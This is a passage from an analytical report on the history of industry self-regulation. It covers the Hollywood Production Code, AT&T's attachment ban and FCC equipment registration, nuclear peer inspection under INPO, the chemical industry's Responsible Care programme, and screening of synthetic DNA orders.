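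Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, compares this account to a film plot in which Breen and the Legion rescue a fallen woman. He sees the 1934 agreement as the culmination of long negotiations in which economics mattered more than the content of films. The Flinders history adds that Breen and Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher, had encouraged the bishops to act. The campaign was meant to get the companies to enforce a code they already had. The companies then exaggerated their earlier failure, because a dramatic conversion would help them fend off federal regulation.

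The bishops' demands also suited the companies. By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation, and many independent exhibitors wanted such regulation to end block booking. The bishops said they had no wish to tell companies how to run their business, so an agreement with them would tighten control of films while leaving the majors' theatres and contracts alone. As in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, the companies made a concession that would cost them less than the likely law.

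Koppes treats the Code mainly as cartel discipline. The new administration kept any one studio from using illicit films to gain an advantage over the others, and Quigley said Hays privately welcomed the campaign against Hollywood. Cartel discipline explains the penalties and the abolition of the jury better than religious pressure does, because these changes addressed the companies' own problem with cheating.

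Koppes is less convincing when he argues that government censorship also gave the majors useful stability. He points out that they never tried to overturn the *Mutual* ruling. But according to the Flinders history, the association failed to abolish any censorship board or to win recognition of sound films as protected speech, which suggests it wanted both. The majors may have come to tolerate state censors without wanting them.

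The Philadelphia boycott hurt mainly independent theatres, so its direct cost to the majors was probably modest. But the threat of a national boycott, when several majors were bankrupt or close to it, helped Hays get their agreement. Before the Church's campaign, the majors had the same theatres and the same reason to restrain one another, but had not managed to do so. The Church influenced the Code's content and the timing of its enforcement, while the majors' theatres made that enforcement possible.

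Attendance recovered to perhaps 80 million a week by 1936 and reached as many as 90 million during the Second World War. The industry prospered under the Code, but the growth can't be credited to the Code because the economic recovery and wartime wages could also explain it.

### Why the seal lost its power

The Supreme Court decided the antitrust case on 3 May 1948, though some accounts, including Koppes's and Digital History's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, give 1947. The lower court modified its decree in February 1947, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Judgment as to the Paramount Defendants*, which may explain the error. Koppes also calls the decision unanimous, but the vote was 7 to 1, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc. et al*.

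The Court upheld findings that the companies had fixed admission prices and discriminated against small exhibitors, and it upheld the ban on compulsory block booking. The lower court had refused to order the majors to sell their theatres, and the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. The majors gave up their chains over the following decade.

The justices also remarked that they had no doubt films came under the constitutional protection of the press. They made this a holding on 26 May 1952, in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson*. New York had banned *The Miracle* as sacrilegious because the Italian film is about a woman who believes her baby is Christ. Its distributor, Joseph Burstyn, won a unanimous ruling, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Burstyn v. Wilson*. The Court did not declare all censorship unconstitutional.

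In 1953 Breen's office refused a seal to Otto Preminger's mildly risqué comedy *The Moon Is Blue*. He released it anyway and made money. This was five years after the antitrust ruling and one year after *Burstyn*, so we can't tell from the date which ruling mattered more.

Television was also drawing audiences away. By the mid-1950s weekly attendance had halved, and the remaining exhibitors had more reason to show films people could not see at home. Foreign films gave them a supply from outside the Hollywood studios. Koppes reports that between 1946 and 1956 foreign films rose from 19 to 43 per cent of the features the major companies showed.

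The studios' sale of their theatres removed the Code's main penalty, and the end of compulsory block booking freed independent theatres to choose their films. Television and foreign films gave exhibitors a reason to use that freedom. *Burstyn* weakened the threat of official censorship that had kept the companies united behind the Code, though it did not affect the seal directly because it limited governments, not trade associations.

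Divestiture was probably the main reason open defiance became profitable, since nothing else removed the penalty that had made the seal effective. Knowing which theatres showed *The Moon Is Blue* would help test this. If they were mostly independents that could always have shown unsealed films, television and changing tastes would explain more of the change.

The industry replaced the Code with ratings only on 1 November 1968, according to Today in Civil Liberties History, twenty years after the antitrust ruling. Divestiture does not explain this delay. The Code's drafters had rejected separate films for adults because the large theatres needed a mass audience of all ages. British theatres had long restricted some films to adults. As families stayed at home to watch television, American companies lost much of their commercial reason to make every film suitable for everyone.

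## Telephones, 1907 to 1984

Unlike independent film producers, who could submit a film for the Production Code seal, American makers of telephone equipment had no way to submit their products for approval for much of the twentieth century. The telephone companies forbade customers to attach any equipment the companies had not supplied, even if it was harmless, and said the ban protected the network and repair workers.

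### How one company came to control the network

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies opened. By 1907 they had about half of the country's roughly six million telephones, and the Bell System, a group of companies under the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), had the rest. Many towns had two telephone companies whose customers could not call each other.

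Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907 and adopted the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". He wanted AT&T to control a single network on which any customer could reach any other. AT&T bought independent telephone companies and a controlling interest in Western Union, the telegraph company, and the Justice Department began to consider an antitrust case. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, promised the government that AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies without official approval, and connect independents to its long-distance lines.

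The Kingsbury Commitment averted the lawsuit but did not bring back competition. Companies traded exchanges until most towns had only one, and in 1921 Congress made it easier for AT&T to resume buying independent companies. By mid-century the Bell System had about four-fifths of American telephones, which alone gives an HHI of 6,400. That figure understates the concentration, since most of the remaining independents had local monopolies of their own.

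Bell also had its own equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. According to *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, Western Electric made almost all customers' equipment until the 1970s. This may be exaggerated, because a federal appeals court noted in 1977 that telephone companies bought a substantial part of their equipment from independent manufacturers. But those manufacturers still had to sell through the telephone companies to reach most customers.

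The ban on outside equipment probably began as a term of the lease, because Bell had leased telephones to its customers since the 1870s. The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to file tariffs with the new FCC, setting out their prices and conditions of service. These tariffs forbade "foreign attachments" and let the companies cut off customers who used them. The nationwide ban therefore came well after the market had concentrated.

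### A cup on the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. The telephone companies told sellers and users that the tariffs prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948.

AT&T argued that the Hush-A-Phone caused harm because it distorted speech, giving anyone who talked to a user a bad call (History of Computer Communications). The FCC took seven years to decide. It found that the device did not physically damage the network but did impair the service, and ruled for AT&T on that ground.

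The appeals court in Washington reversed this in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). A user who pressed the cup tightly against the face could reduce the sound by up to 13 decibels, to about a twentieth of its normal power. But only the two people on the call noticed, and cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which the companies did not object to, had much the same effect. The judges held that the tariffs interfered with a customer's right to use a telephone in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

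The D.C. Circuit also remarked that the procedure seemed inherently unfair. AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission and could lose years of sales even if it won the argument about safety.

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to permit any device that did not harm the telephone companies' employees or equipment or impair the service. AT&T's revised tariff, filed that April, still prohibited devices that connected the network to other communications equipment.

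### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. An operator at a two-way radio station placed a telephone handset in the device's cradle, and the caller could then talk to someone in a truck or on an oil rig. The Carterfone had no wired connection to the telephone line. Telephone companies warned customers not to use it and AT&T cut off service to some who did, so Carter brought an antitrust suit. The court asked the FCC to decide whether the telephone tariff was lawful.

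The companies on each side show who benefited from the rule. The American Petroleum Institute and a retailers' research body, which represented business customers, joined the case to support Carter. The association of independent telephone companies supported AT&T. The independents were AT&T's former rivals, but each also had a local monopoly to protect.

An FCC hearing examiner found in 1967 that the Carterfone was harmless, but he would not condemn the tariff's general ban because he feared serious harm to the network. The commissioners nonetheless struck down the tariff in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), declaring that it had been unlawful from the start because it barred harmless devices along with harmful ones. Not knowing whether the Carterfone was safe did not excuse AT&T, since the tariff would have barred the device either way.

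AT&T had argued that a company responsible for the whole telephone system had to control every part of it. It said that with several suppliers, nobody would be clearly responsible for a fault, and outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered that telephone companies could still block devices that actually caused harm, and could set reasonable technical standards and revise them when the network changed. Owners whose devices no longer complied would have to modify them or stop using them.

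### AT&T's connecting device

From January 1969, AT&T's new tariffs let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective connecting device from the telephone company. Customers could not supply their own unit for dialling and other control signals. Critics told the FCC that these restrictions again presumed harm without evidence, but the FCC let the tariffs take effect without a hearing.

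Customers who rented equipment from the telephone company did not need the connecting device, so it added to the cost of every competing product. This was a clear case of raising rivals' costs, even if AT&T made no profit on the device. The telephone companies maintained that their charges only covered their costs. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of connecting device, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE, or customer premises equipment, means telephones and anything else a customer plugs in). By July 1978 customers were using 1.16 million connecting devices.

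Some manufacturers sued AT&T. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, won a jury verdict that AT&T had used the connecting-device requirement to monopolise the equipment market, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983.

### Which dangers were real

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical case. The Academy's panel had a chairman from the research organisation MITRE and 14 other members, including an AT&T assistant vice president and a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Other members worked for companies such as Xerox and Univac, which made equipment that customers wanted to connect.

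The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection to the telephone network would be harmful and that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. Its chapter on transmission and protection considerations describes several dangers.

One danger was electric shock. Repair workers handled telephone wires with bare hands because the wires were too fine and closely packed for gloves, and some cables held 2,700 pairs. A badly made or installed device could put 110-volt household current on a line, which could kill a worker, and the existing protectors usually would not react to that voltage. The panel thought this was perhaps the easiest danger to prevent, because the current could enter only where the customer's equipment met the line.

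Excessive signal power could add noise to other customers' calls. Long-distance systems sent many calls at once, sometimes thousands, through the same amplifiers. These systems worked best when each channel averaged about 0.025 milliwatts. Weaker signals were harder to hear over background hiss, while stronger ones caused the amplifiers to mix the channels together, producing noise that grew faster than the signals did.

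The power limit in AT&T's tariff followed from this figure. Not every channel is in use at once, and people on a call usually take turns speaking, so engineers could allow each user about twice the average, or 0.05 milliwatts. A signal typically lost about a fifth of its power between the local exchange and the point where engineers measured its power. The limit at the exchange was therefore 0.05 / 0.8, or about 0.063 milliwatts, averaged over three seconds.

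People talking on the telephone had no reason to exceed this limit, but people sending computer data did, because a stronger signal reduced their own errors while adding noise to other people's calls. This is the kind of collective action problem Olson described, and a shared limit is a reasonable answer to it.

False control signals were another danger. Long-distance exchanges used a 2,600-hertz tone to communicate with one another, and their receivers responded to any signal between about 2,450 and 2,750 hertz unless the line carried at least as much power at lower speech frequencies. A device that sent a steady tone in that range could disconnect a call or cause a billing error. But banning attachments could not remove this weakness, because the tone also worked through an ordinary mouthpiece. Hobbyists known as phone phreaks made free calls by sending the tone with whistles and home-made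 tone generators.

Finally, a faulty device could cause crosstalk, in which callers hear other people's conversations. The two wires of a telephone line must be electrically balanced to prevent this. Accidentally grounding one wire made crosstalk 20 decibels worse, a hundredfold increase in power, and grounding one wire in each of two lines could make it up to 60 decibels worse, a millionfold increase. Such faults were hard to trace because the customer who caused one might notice nothing wrong.

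The dangers were real, but they came from bad design, installation or maintenance, and a telephone company's own equipment could also cause them. The ban also covered the Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone, neither of which had a wired connection that could put household current on the line.

The National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that either AT&T's connecting devices or a programme of standards with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance could protect the network, and that the two could be used together. The panel saw no technical reason why either approach should significantly restrict innovation, and left the choice between them to others because it depended on economics and industrial structure.

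### Evidence of harm after 1968

In April 1973 the association of state utility regulators and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment. They concluded that letting customers connect their own equipment had already made telephone service worse. The FCC reviewed the same data and reported five weeks later that it found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications.

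The FCC's comparison is more informative because we can learn little about the safety of customers' equipment from a list of its faults unless we know how often the companies' own equipment failed. But the comparison doesn't show that direct connection was safe, because most customers were still connecting through AT&T's protective devices, and those devices might explain the result.

A 1974 dispute came closer to testing direct connection. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a connecting device. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but a design fault meant that the machine could in some circumstances. Phonemate agreed to build protective circuitry from AT&T into every machine. AT&T was right about the danger in this case, but a manufacturer could remove it by building protection into the product.

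The evidence from after direct connection began is mostly indirect. In 1999 the FCC held public meetings with telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories on loosening its rules. According to the FCC's summary, participants thought that networks still needed protection and that few, if any, of the existing technical requirements were unnecessary. They also thought private bodies could take over most of the work. The telephone companies would probably not have accepted this if approved equipment had been injuring their workers or disrupting service.

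### Registration with the FCC

The FCC adopted a certification programme in 1975, with 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications. A manufacturer could register a model by showing that it met the specifications, and customers could then plug it directly into the network. Customers could still connect unregistered devices through AT&T's connecting device. The telephone companies also had to register their own equipment, although the FCC exempted almost all equipment already in use.

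| | Ban on attachments | AT&T's connecting device | FCC registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | Until 1968 | From 1969 | From 1977 |
| A safe product from an outside maker | Usually barred | Allowed through the device | Plugged in directly |
| Telephone companies' own equipment | Exempt | Exempt | Covered, except most existing equipment |
| Cost to an outside maker | Lost sales | Extra cost for each customer's connection | Testing and redesign for each model |

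Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. Almost all the judges of the Fourth Circuit appeals court had to withdraw, reportedly because they owned AT&T shares, so judges from another circuit made up most of the panel. The panel upheld the programme by two votes to one in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

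Certification could replace a single supplier because a badly designed telephone can harm other people only through what it sends down the line, and engineers can measure its voltage, signal power, frequencies and balance at the plug. The Academy's panel had found that limits on these could be written clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to follow. The FCC had to check only that a telephone would not damage the network or other people's service, not that it was well made or pleasant to use. Underwriters Laboratories checked electrical goods for fire insurers in much the same way.

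AT&T's engineers had already done much of the work behind the FCC's first specifications. The FCC acknowledged that it based them largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few people outside those companies understood how equipment affected the network. AT&T could therefore have published its standards and tested other makers' products against them decades earlier.

Certification had its own weaknesses. A unit of a certified model can still develop a fault years later, which is why the Academy's panel also wanted controls on installation and maintenance. Registration was also a fixed cost. One independent manufacturer said that redesigning its products could cost $500,000, which would add $5 to each telephone if spread over 100,000 of them, but $100 if spread over 5,000. A small manufacturer might have found the connecting device cheaper, and the FCC still allowed that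 option.

### Who would pay for cheap home telephones

AT&T's strongest defence cited both real dangers and its duty to serve everyone. State regulators kept home telephone service cheap by letting companies charge businesses more than cost for switchboards and other equipment. If businesses bought this equipment elsewhere, this subsidy would disappear and home customers would pay more. The state regulators' association estimated that this would cost consumers $360–740 million a year by 1980. Bell put its own cost of complying with registration at $94 million in the first year.

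Judge Widener, dissenting in the Fourth Circuit case, found this persuasive. He thought it irresponsible of the FCC to act without studying the effect on home customers, who would bear the risk if its forecasts were wrong. He also said the companies had not yet lost much revenue because few customers would buy a telephone and rent protective circuitry when they could just rent a telephone.

The majority replied that states could still subsidise home service by charging businesses more for their lines, which the telephone companies supplied without competition. A company could also ask the FCC for an exemption if it showed serious economic injury. The majority considered Bell's cost estimate poorly documented, and noted that changes the companies had suggested had already saved an estimated $250 million.

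The majority also found the companies' position inconsistent. The companies had justified the connecting device solely as protection against technical harm and said they charged only what it cost them. If so, they would lose no revenue directly by giving it up. They could lose revenue only if the device had been keeping customers from buying rivals' equipment, as its critics alleged.

Widener's dissent is right that the FCC should have looked harder at home rates. But his argument is about who should pay for the telephone network, and it would be the same if every rival product were perfectly safe. It can therefore justify a monopoly on equipment, but not a safety rule that bars safe equipment.

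The telephone industry tried once more to keep part of the monopoly. In 1977 the chairman of United Telecommunications, a large independent company, proposed that every basic line should include one telephone that the telephone company owned and maintained. He cited safety and low local rates among his reasons. The FCC rejected the idea in August 1978.

### The equipment market after registration

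By 2000 customers could choose from many makers' telephones at very low prices, as well as computer modems and equipment for people with disabilities. The FCC credited its registration rules with helping create this competitive market. The agency was judging its own policy, and cheaper electronics would have lowered prices anyway. But manufacturers could not have sold most of these products directly to customers under the old ban, so the rules deserve some credit.

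On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government antitrust suit, but kept its equipment maker, Western Electric. The local companies therefore lost their main commercial reason to exclude other manufacturers' equipment. They still wanted technical limits on what customers could connect, which suggests that their concern for the network had been genuine, even though the ban on outside equipment had also protected Bell's sales.

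The FCC later stopped approving equipment. The Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) describes the order, under which an industry council took over publishing the technical criteria and manufacturers could either have a private body certify their products or declare compliance themselves.

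## Nuclear power, chemicals and synthetic DNA, 1979 to the 2010s

In the 1970s most American electric utilities, like the Bell companies, were the only seller in their territory. But no parent company linked them, and those that ran nuclear plants had little to do with one another. Officials who described that period to Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the industry's self-regulation, portrayed each utility as an "island unto itself". This changed within nine months of an accident in 1979.

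### Peer inspection in nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended strict government standards and told the industry also to set and police its own. Two months after the commission's report, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010.

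INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that one inspection and had to come from a utility other than the one under review. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them on site, and covered maintenance, training, radiation exposure and how operators performed in a control-room simulator.

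Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

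The grades also affected insurance. Plant owners insured their own sites against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by its policyholders. Its staff could look at the grades at INPO's office, and it charged lower premiums for sites with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried.

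The Hartford boiler insurer had employed its own inspectors, whereas the nuclear insurer relied on INPO's. Because the nuclear insurer was a mutual, a badly run plant could cost the other utilities money directly as well as damage their reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when the risk is catastrophic and the insurer is a specialist, ideally a mutual. Nuclear insurance meets both conditions.

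INPO first showed that it could discipline a member company in the case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems, and they later found operators asleep on the job. In a letter to the company, INPO blamed the corporate organisation as well as the plant, and said it had raised the same complaints with a special nuclear oversight committee in August 1987. By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had ordered the plant to close. INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

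The case shows both the strength and the limits of INPO's power, since more than two years passed between its first findings and the shutdown, and the NRC, not INPO, closed the plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. But those companies knew that INPO could go to the NRC if they refused.

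*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) calls industry consortia key to better safety in nuclear power. The record since 1980 is consistent with this. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and their operators were gaining experience. All the utilities belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether an inspector that depends on the industry's money can be impartial. These criticisms are hard to check because INPO shows each plant's results only to utility executives and site managers, though it reports serious problems to the NRC.

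There is little sign that INPO protected incumbents from rivals. Each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned. With a budget of $99 million in 2010 and 104 reactors, that was just under $1 million per reactor, so small utilities were at no particular disadvantage. Any new operator would have had to join in order to get insurance, but the reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the industry from expanding for three decades, so there were hardly any new operators to keep out. Nor did most of the founders compete for the same customers. (As with the telephone companies, a national HHI hides these local monopolies. For 26 utilities of equal size it would be only 385.)

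### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another Union Carbide plant leaked in the United States the following year. The share of Americans who viewed the whole chemical industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

Dow Chemical's Canadian subsidiary had already found that people who lived within six kilometres of a Dow plant had specific opinions about Dow, while people farther away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry. This is unusually direct evidence of the reputation commons, the public standing that an industry's firms share.

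Canada's chemical producers launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and their association made it compulsory for members. Members of the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified their own version in October 1989. Von Knebel reports in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* that Dow and Union Carbide championed the programme, partly to head off stricter and more expensive laws. They also helped smaller companies with the technical work, which made joining cheaper. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have had little reason to give this help.

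Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents at plants, workers' health, transport, products and relations with neighbours. They set out what a company should organise, without specifying the results it should achieve. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

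Each company assessed its own progress every year on a six-point scale, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but by the early 2000s it had expelled nobody. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, since it can prevent competitors from agreeing to punish one another.

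In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested the promise of openness by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about their policies, which members were supposed to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

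The programme's main weakness was that a company outside the association could sell the same chemicals without following the codes and still benefit if the industry's reputation improved. King and Lenox counted 130 member companies in 1990, out of roughly 1,500 in the American chemical industry, and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the industry's plants. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) used ten years of data to study why members stayed. He found that they seemed to be maintaining an institution that benefited the industry in general, rather than seeking advantages only members could enjoy.

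Responsible Care members got some private benefits, such as discounts of up to 30 per cent from some brokers on insurance for environmental damage. These may have made it slightly harder for non-members to compete, but nothing suggests that a company needed to join to survive. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a company in many countries could even belong to the national chemical association without joining Responsible Care.

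### Did members pollute less?

American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so economists can test Responsible Care in a way they can't test INPO. King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996.

They first had to add up chemicals of very different toxicity. For each chemical they used the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the authorities, and calculated

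weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released / reportable spill in pounds).

A company must report an arsenic spill of one pound or more, but a rubbing alcohol spill only if it reaches 5,000 pounds. King and Lenox divided each chemical's emissions by its reporting threshold, so 100 pounds of arsenic counts as 100 and 100,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol counts as 20. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

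Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known, or had plants that polluted more than similar plants. From 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that this happened because membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, so a heavy polluter could gain respectability by joining and then face less pressure to improve.

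The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after Responsible Care began than before. Non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members improved at about their old pace. The programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined, though Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

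The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990, relative to other companies, than they were.

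Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised two further objections in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*. First, companies choose whether to join the programme, and those that do may differ in ways that also affect their pollution. A simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to cut emissions, and better if they were going to cut emissions anyway. Second, King and Lenox estimated plants' size in earlier years from reported changes in production, which were unreliable because a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

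To deal with the first problem, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins for that reason, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed there. If many such plants pollute less after their owners join, the programme is probably the cause.

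They found no such improvement. Their article, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of progress.

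The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it in Louisiana. If it does help, New Jersey's local rules directly affect the Louisiana plant's pollution, and the comparison fails. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption, but such tests mostly check whether different outside reasons for joining give consistent answers, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction. The estimate also changed a good deal from an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and found no difference on average, with increases of 7 to 9 per cent in a few versions of the analysis. It is fairly well established that the programme did not reduce its members' pollution before 2002, because both research teams reached that conclusion by different methods, but it is much less certain that the programme made pollution worse.

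### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The programme may have done better at reducing accidents, the kind of harm that occurred at Bhopal. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, matched 2,963 plants with federal records of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced members' accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent.

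The estimate that the programme cut accidents by 69 per cent is probably too high. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* that members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The estimate implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31, nearly four times the rate elsewhere. Members' plants probably were more dangerous, but a gap that large is hard to believe. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. A second method, which paired members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Given members' actual accident rate, that is a fall of nearly 30 per cent, which is more plausible and still worthwhile.

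The same programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because companies already had most of the motive they needed to prevent accidents. An accident costs a company money in damages, lost production and insurance. Closer attention from managers can often prevent one, and a chief executive who has to sign a safety report is more likely to be attentive. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal, so companies faced no penalty for releasing them.

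### Outside auditors

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report to an Australian government research council, described the programme's collective action problems six years before King and Lenox published. In 1996 the American association introduced voluntary reviews by other member companies, but it did not routinely publish the results.

Von Knebel reports that government rules covered about 13 per cent of the programme's content in its early years and about 75 per cent by 2000, so companies could no longer present membership as proof that they did much more than the law required. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, whom the companies still chose and paid themselves. Members had to begin in 2005, finish a first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years, and those that failed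 could lose their membership.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King said that his research with Lenox had helped bring about the reform, and that newer work suggested the reform had improved the programme.

Later studies have not confirmed this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member and non-member plants before and after certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

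These results don't prove that audits are useless, because serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect, and non-members may have been improving for other reasons. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found in an earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), that the programme itself had not significantly reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that it helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. But an auditor who checks whether a company has a management system can find no fault with a plant that still pollutes heavily. If the codes set no limits on emissions, checking compliance more strictly may not reduce emissions.

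### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA receive a genetic sequence from a customer, manufacture the molecule and ship it. This saves biologists a great deal of work, but someone could also order pieces of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, a company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is.

Manufacturers adopted two private standards for such screening in 2009. The anthrax attacks of 2001 had led Congress to pass new bioterrorism laws, and the industry had reason to expect more. Loke reports that four companies held 80 per cent of the market, and that large pharmaceutical companies, which bought a lot of DNA, pressed manufacturers to screen orders. These buyers were more visible to consumers and regulators than their suppliers were, so they had more to lose from a scandal.

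If the four were equal in size and all other firms were tiny, the HHI was about 1,600, below the current US threshold for a highly concentrated market. If one had 50 per cent and the other three had 10 per cent each, it was about 2,800.

In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published its own guidance, which Loke found weaker than either private standard. The companies had therefore offered more than they needed to satisfy the government, although they could not have known this in 2009. Pressure from customers explains the stricter standards better, and v. Engelhardt and Maurer's argument about large buyers would predict such pressure.

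Screening may have made it harder for new companies to enter the market, because a supplier needs software and a database, which cost roughly the same however much it sells, and someone trained to judge suspicious matches. But the pharmaceutical companies were buyers and, like the supermarkets that set food safety standards, would normally gain from having more suppliers. Their involvement makes it less likely that the standards were meant to keep newcomers out, though the four leading suppliers may have welcomed that effect.

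Safety is also a reason to apply the rule to every supplier, however small, because a criminal whom one supplier turns away can try another. Boiler inspection didn't have this problem, since each boiler that the Hartford company inspected became safer whatever happened to the others. Suppose the four leading DNA suppliers make 80 per cent of sales and catch every dangerous order, while the rest of the market doesn't screen at all. A criminal who chose a supplier at random, weighted by sales, would fail 80 per cent of the time, but one who looked for a supplier that doesn't screen would always succeed. Large pharmaceutical buyers can do little about a small supplier that never sells to them, so a voluntary code is likely to leave some gap.

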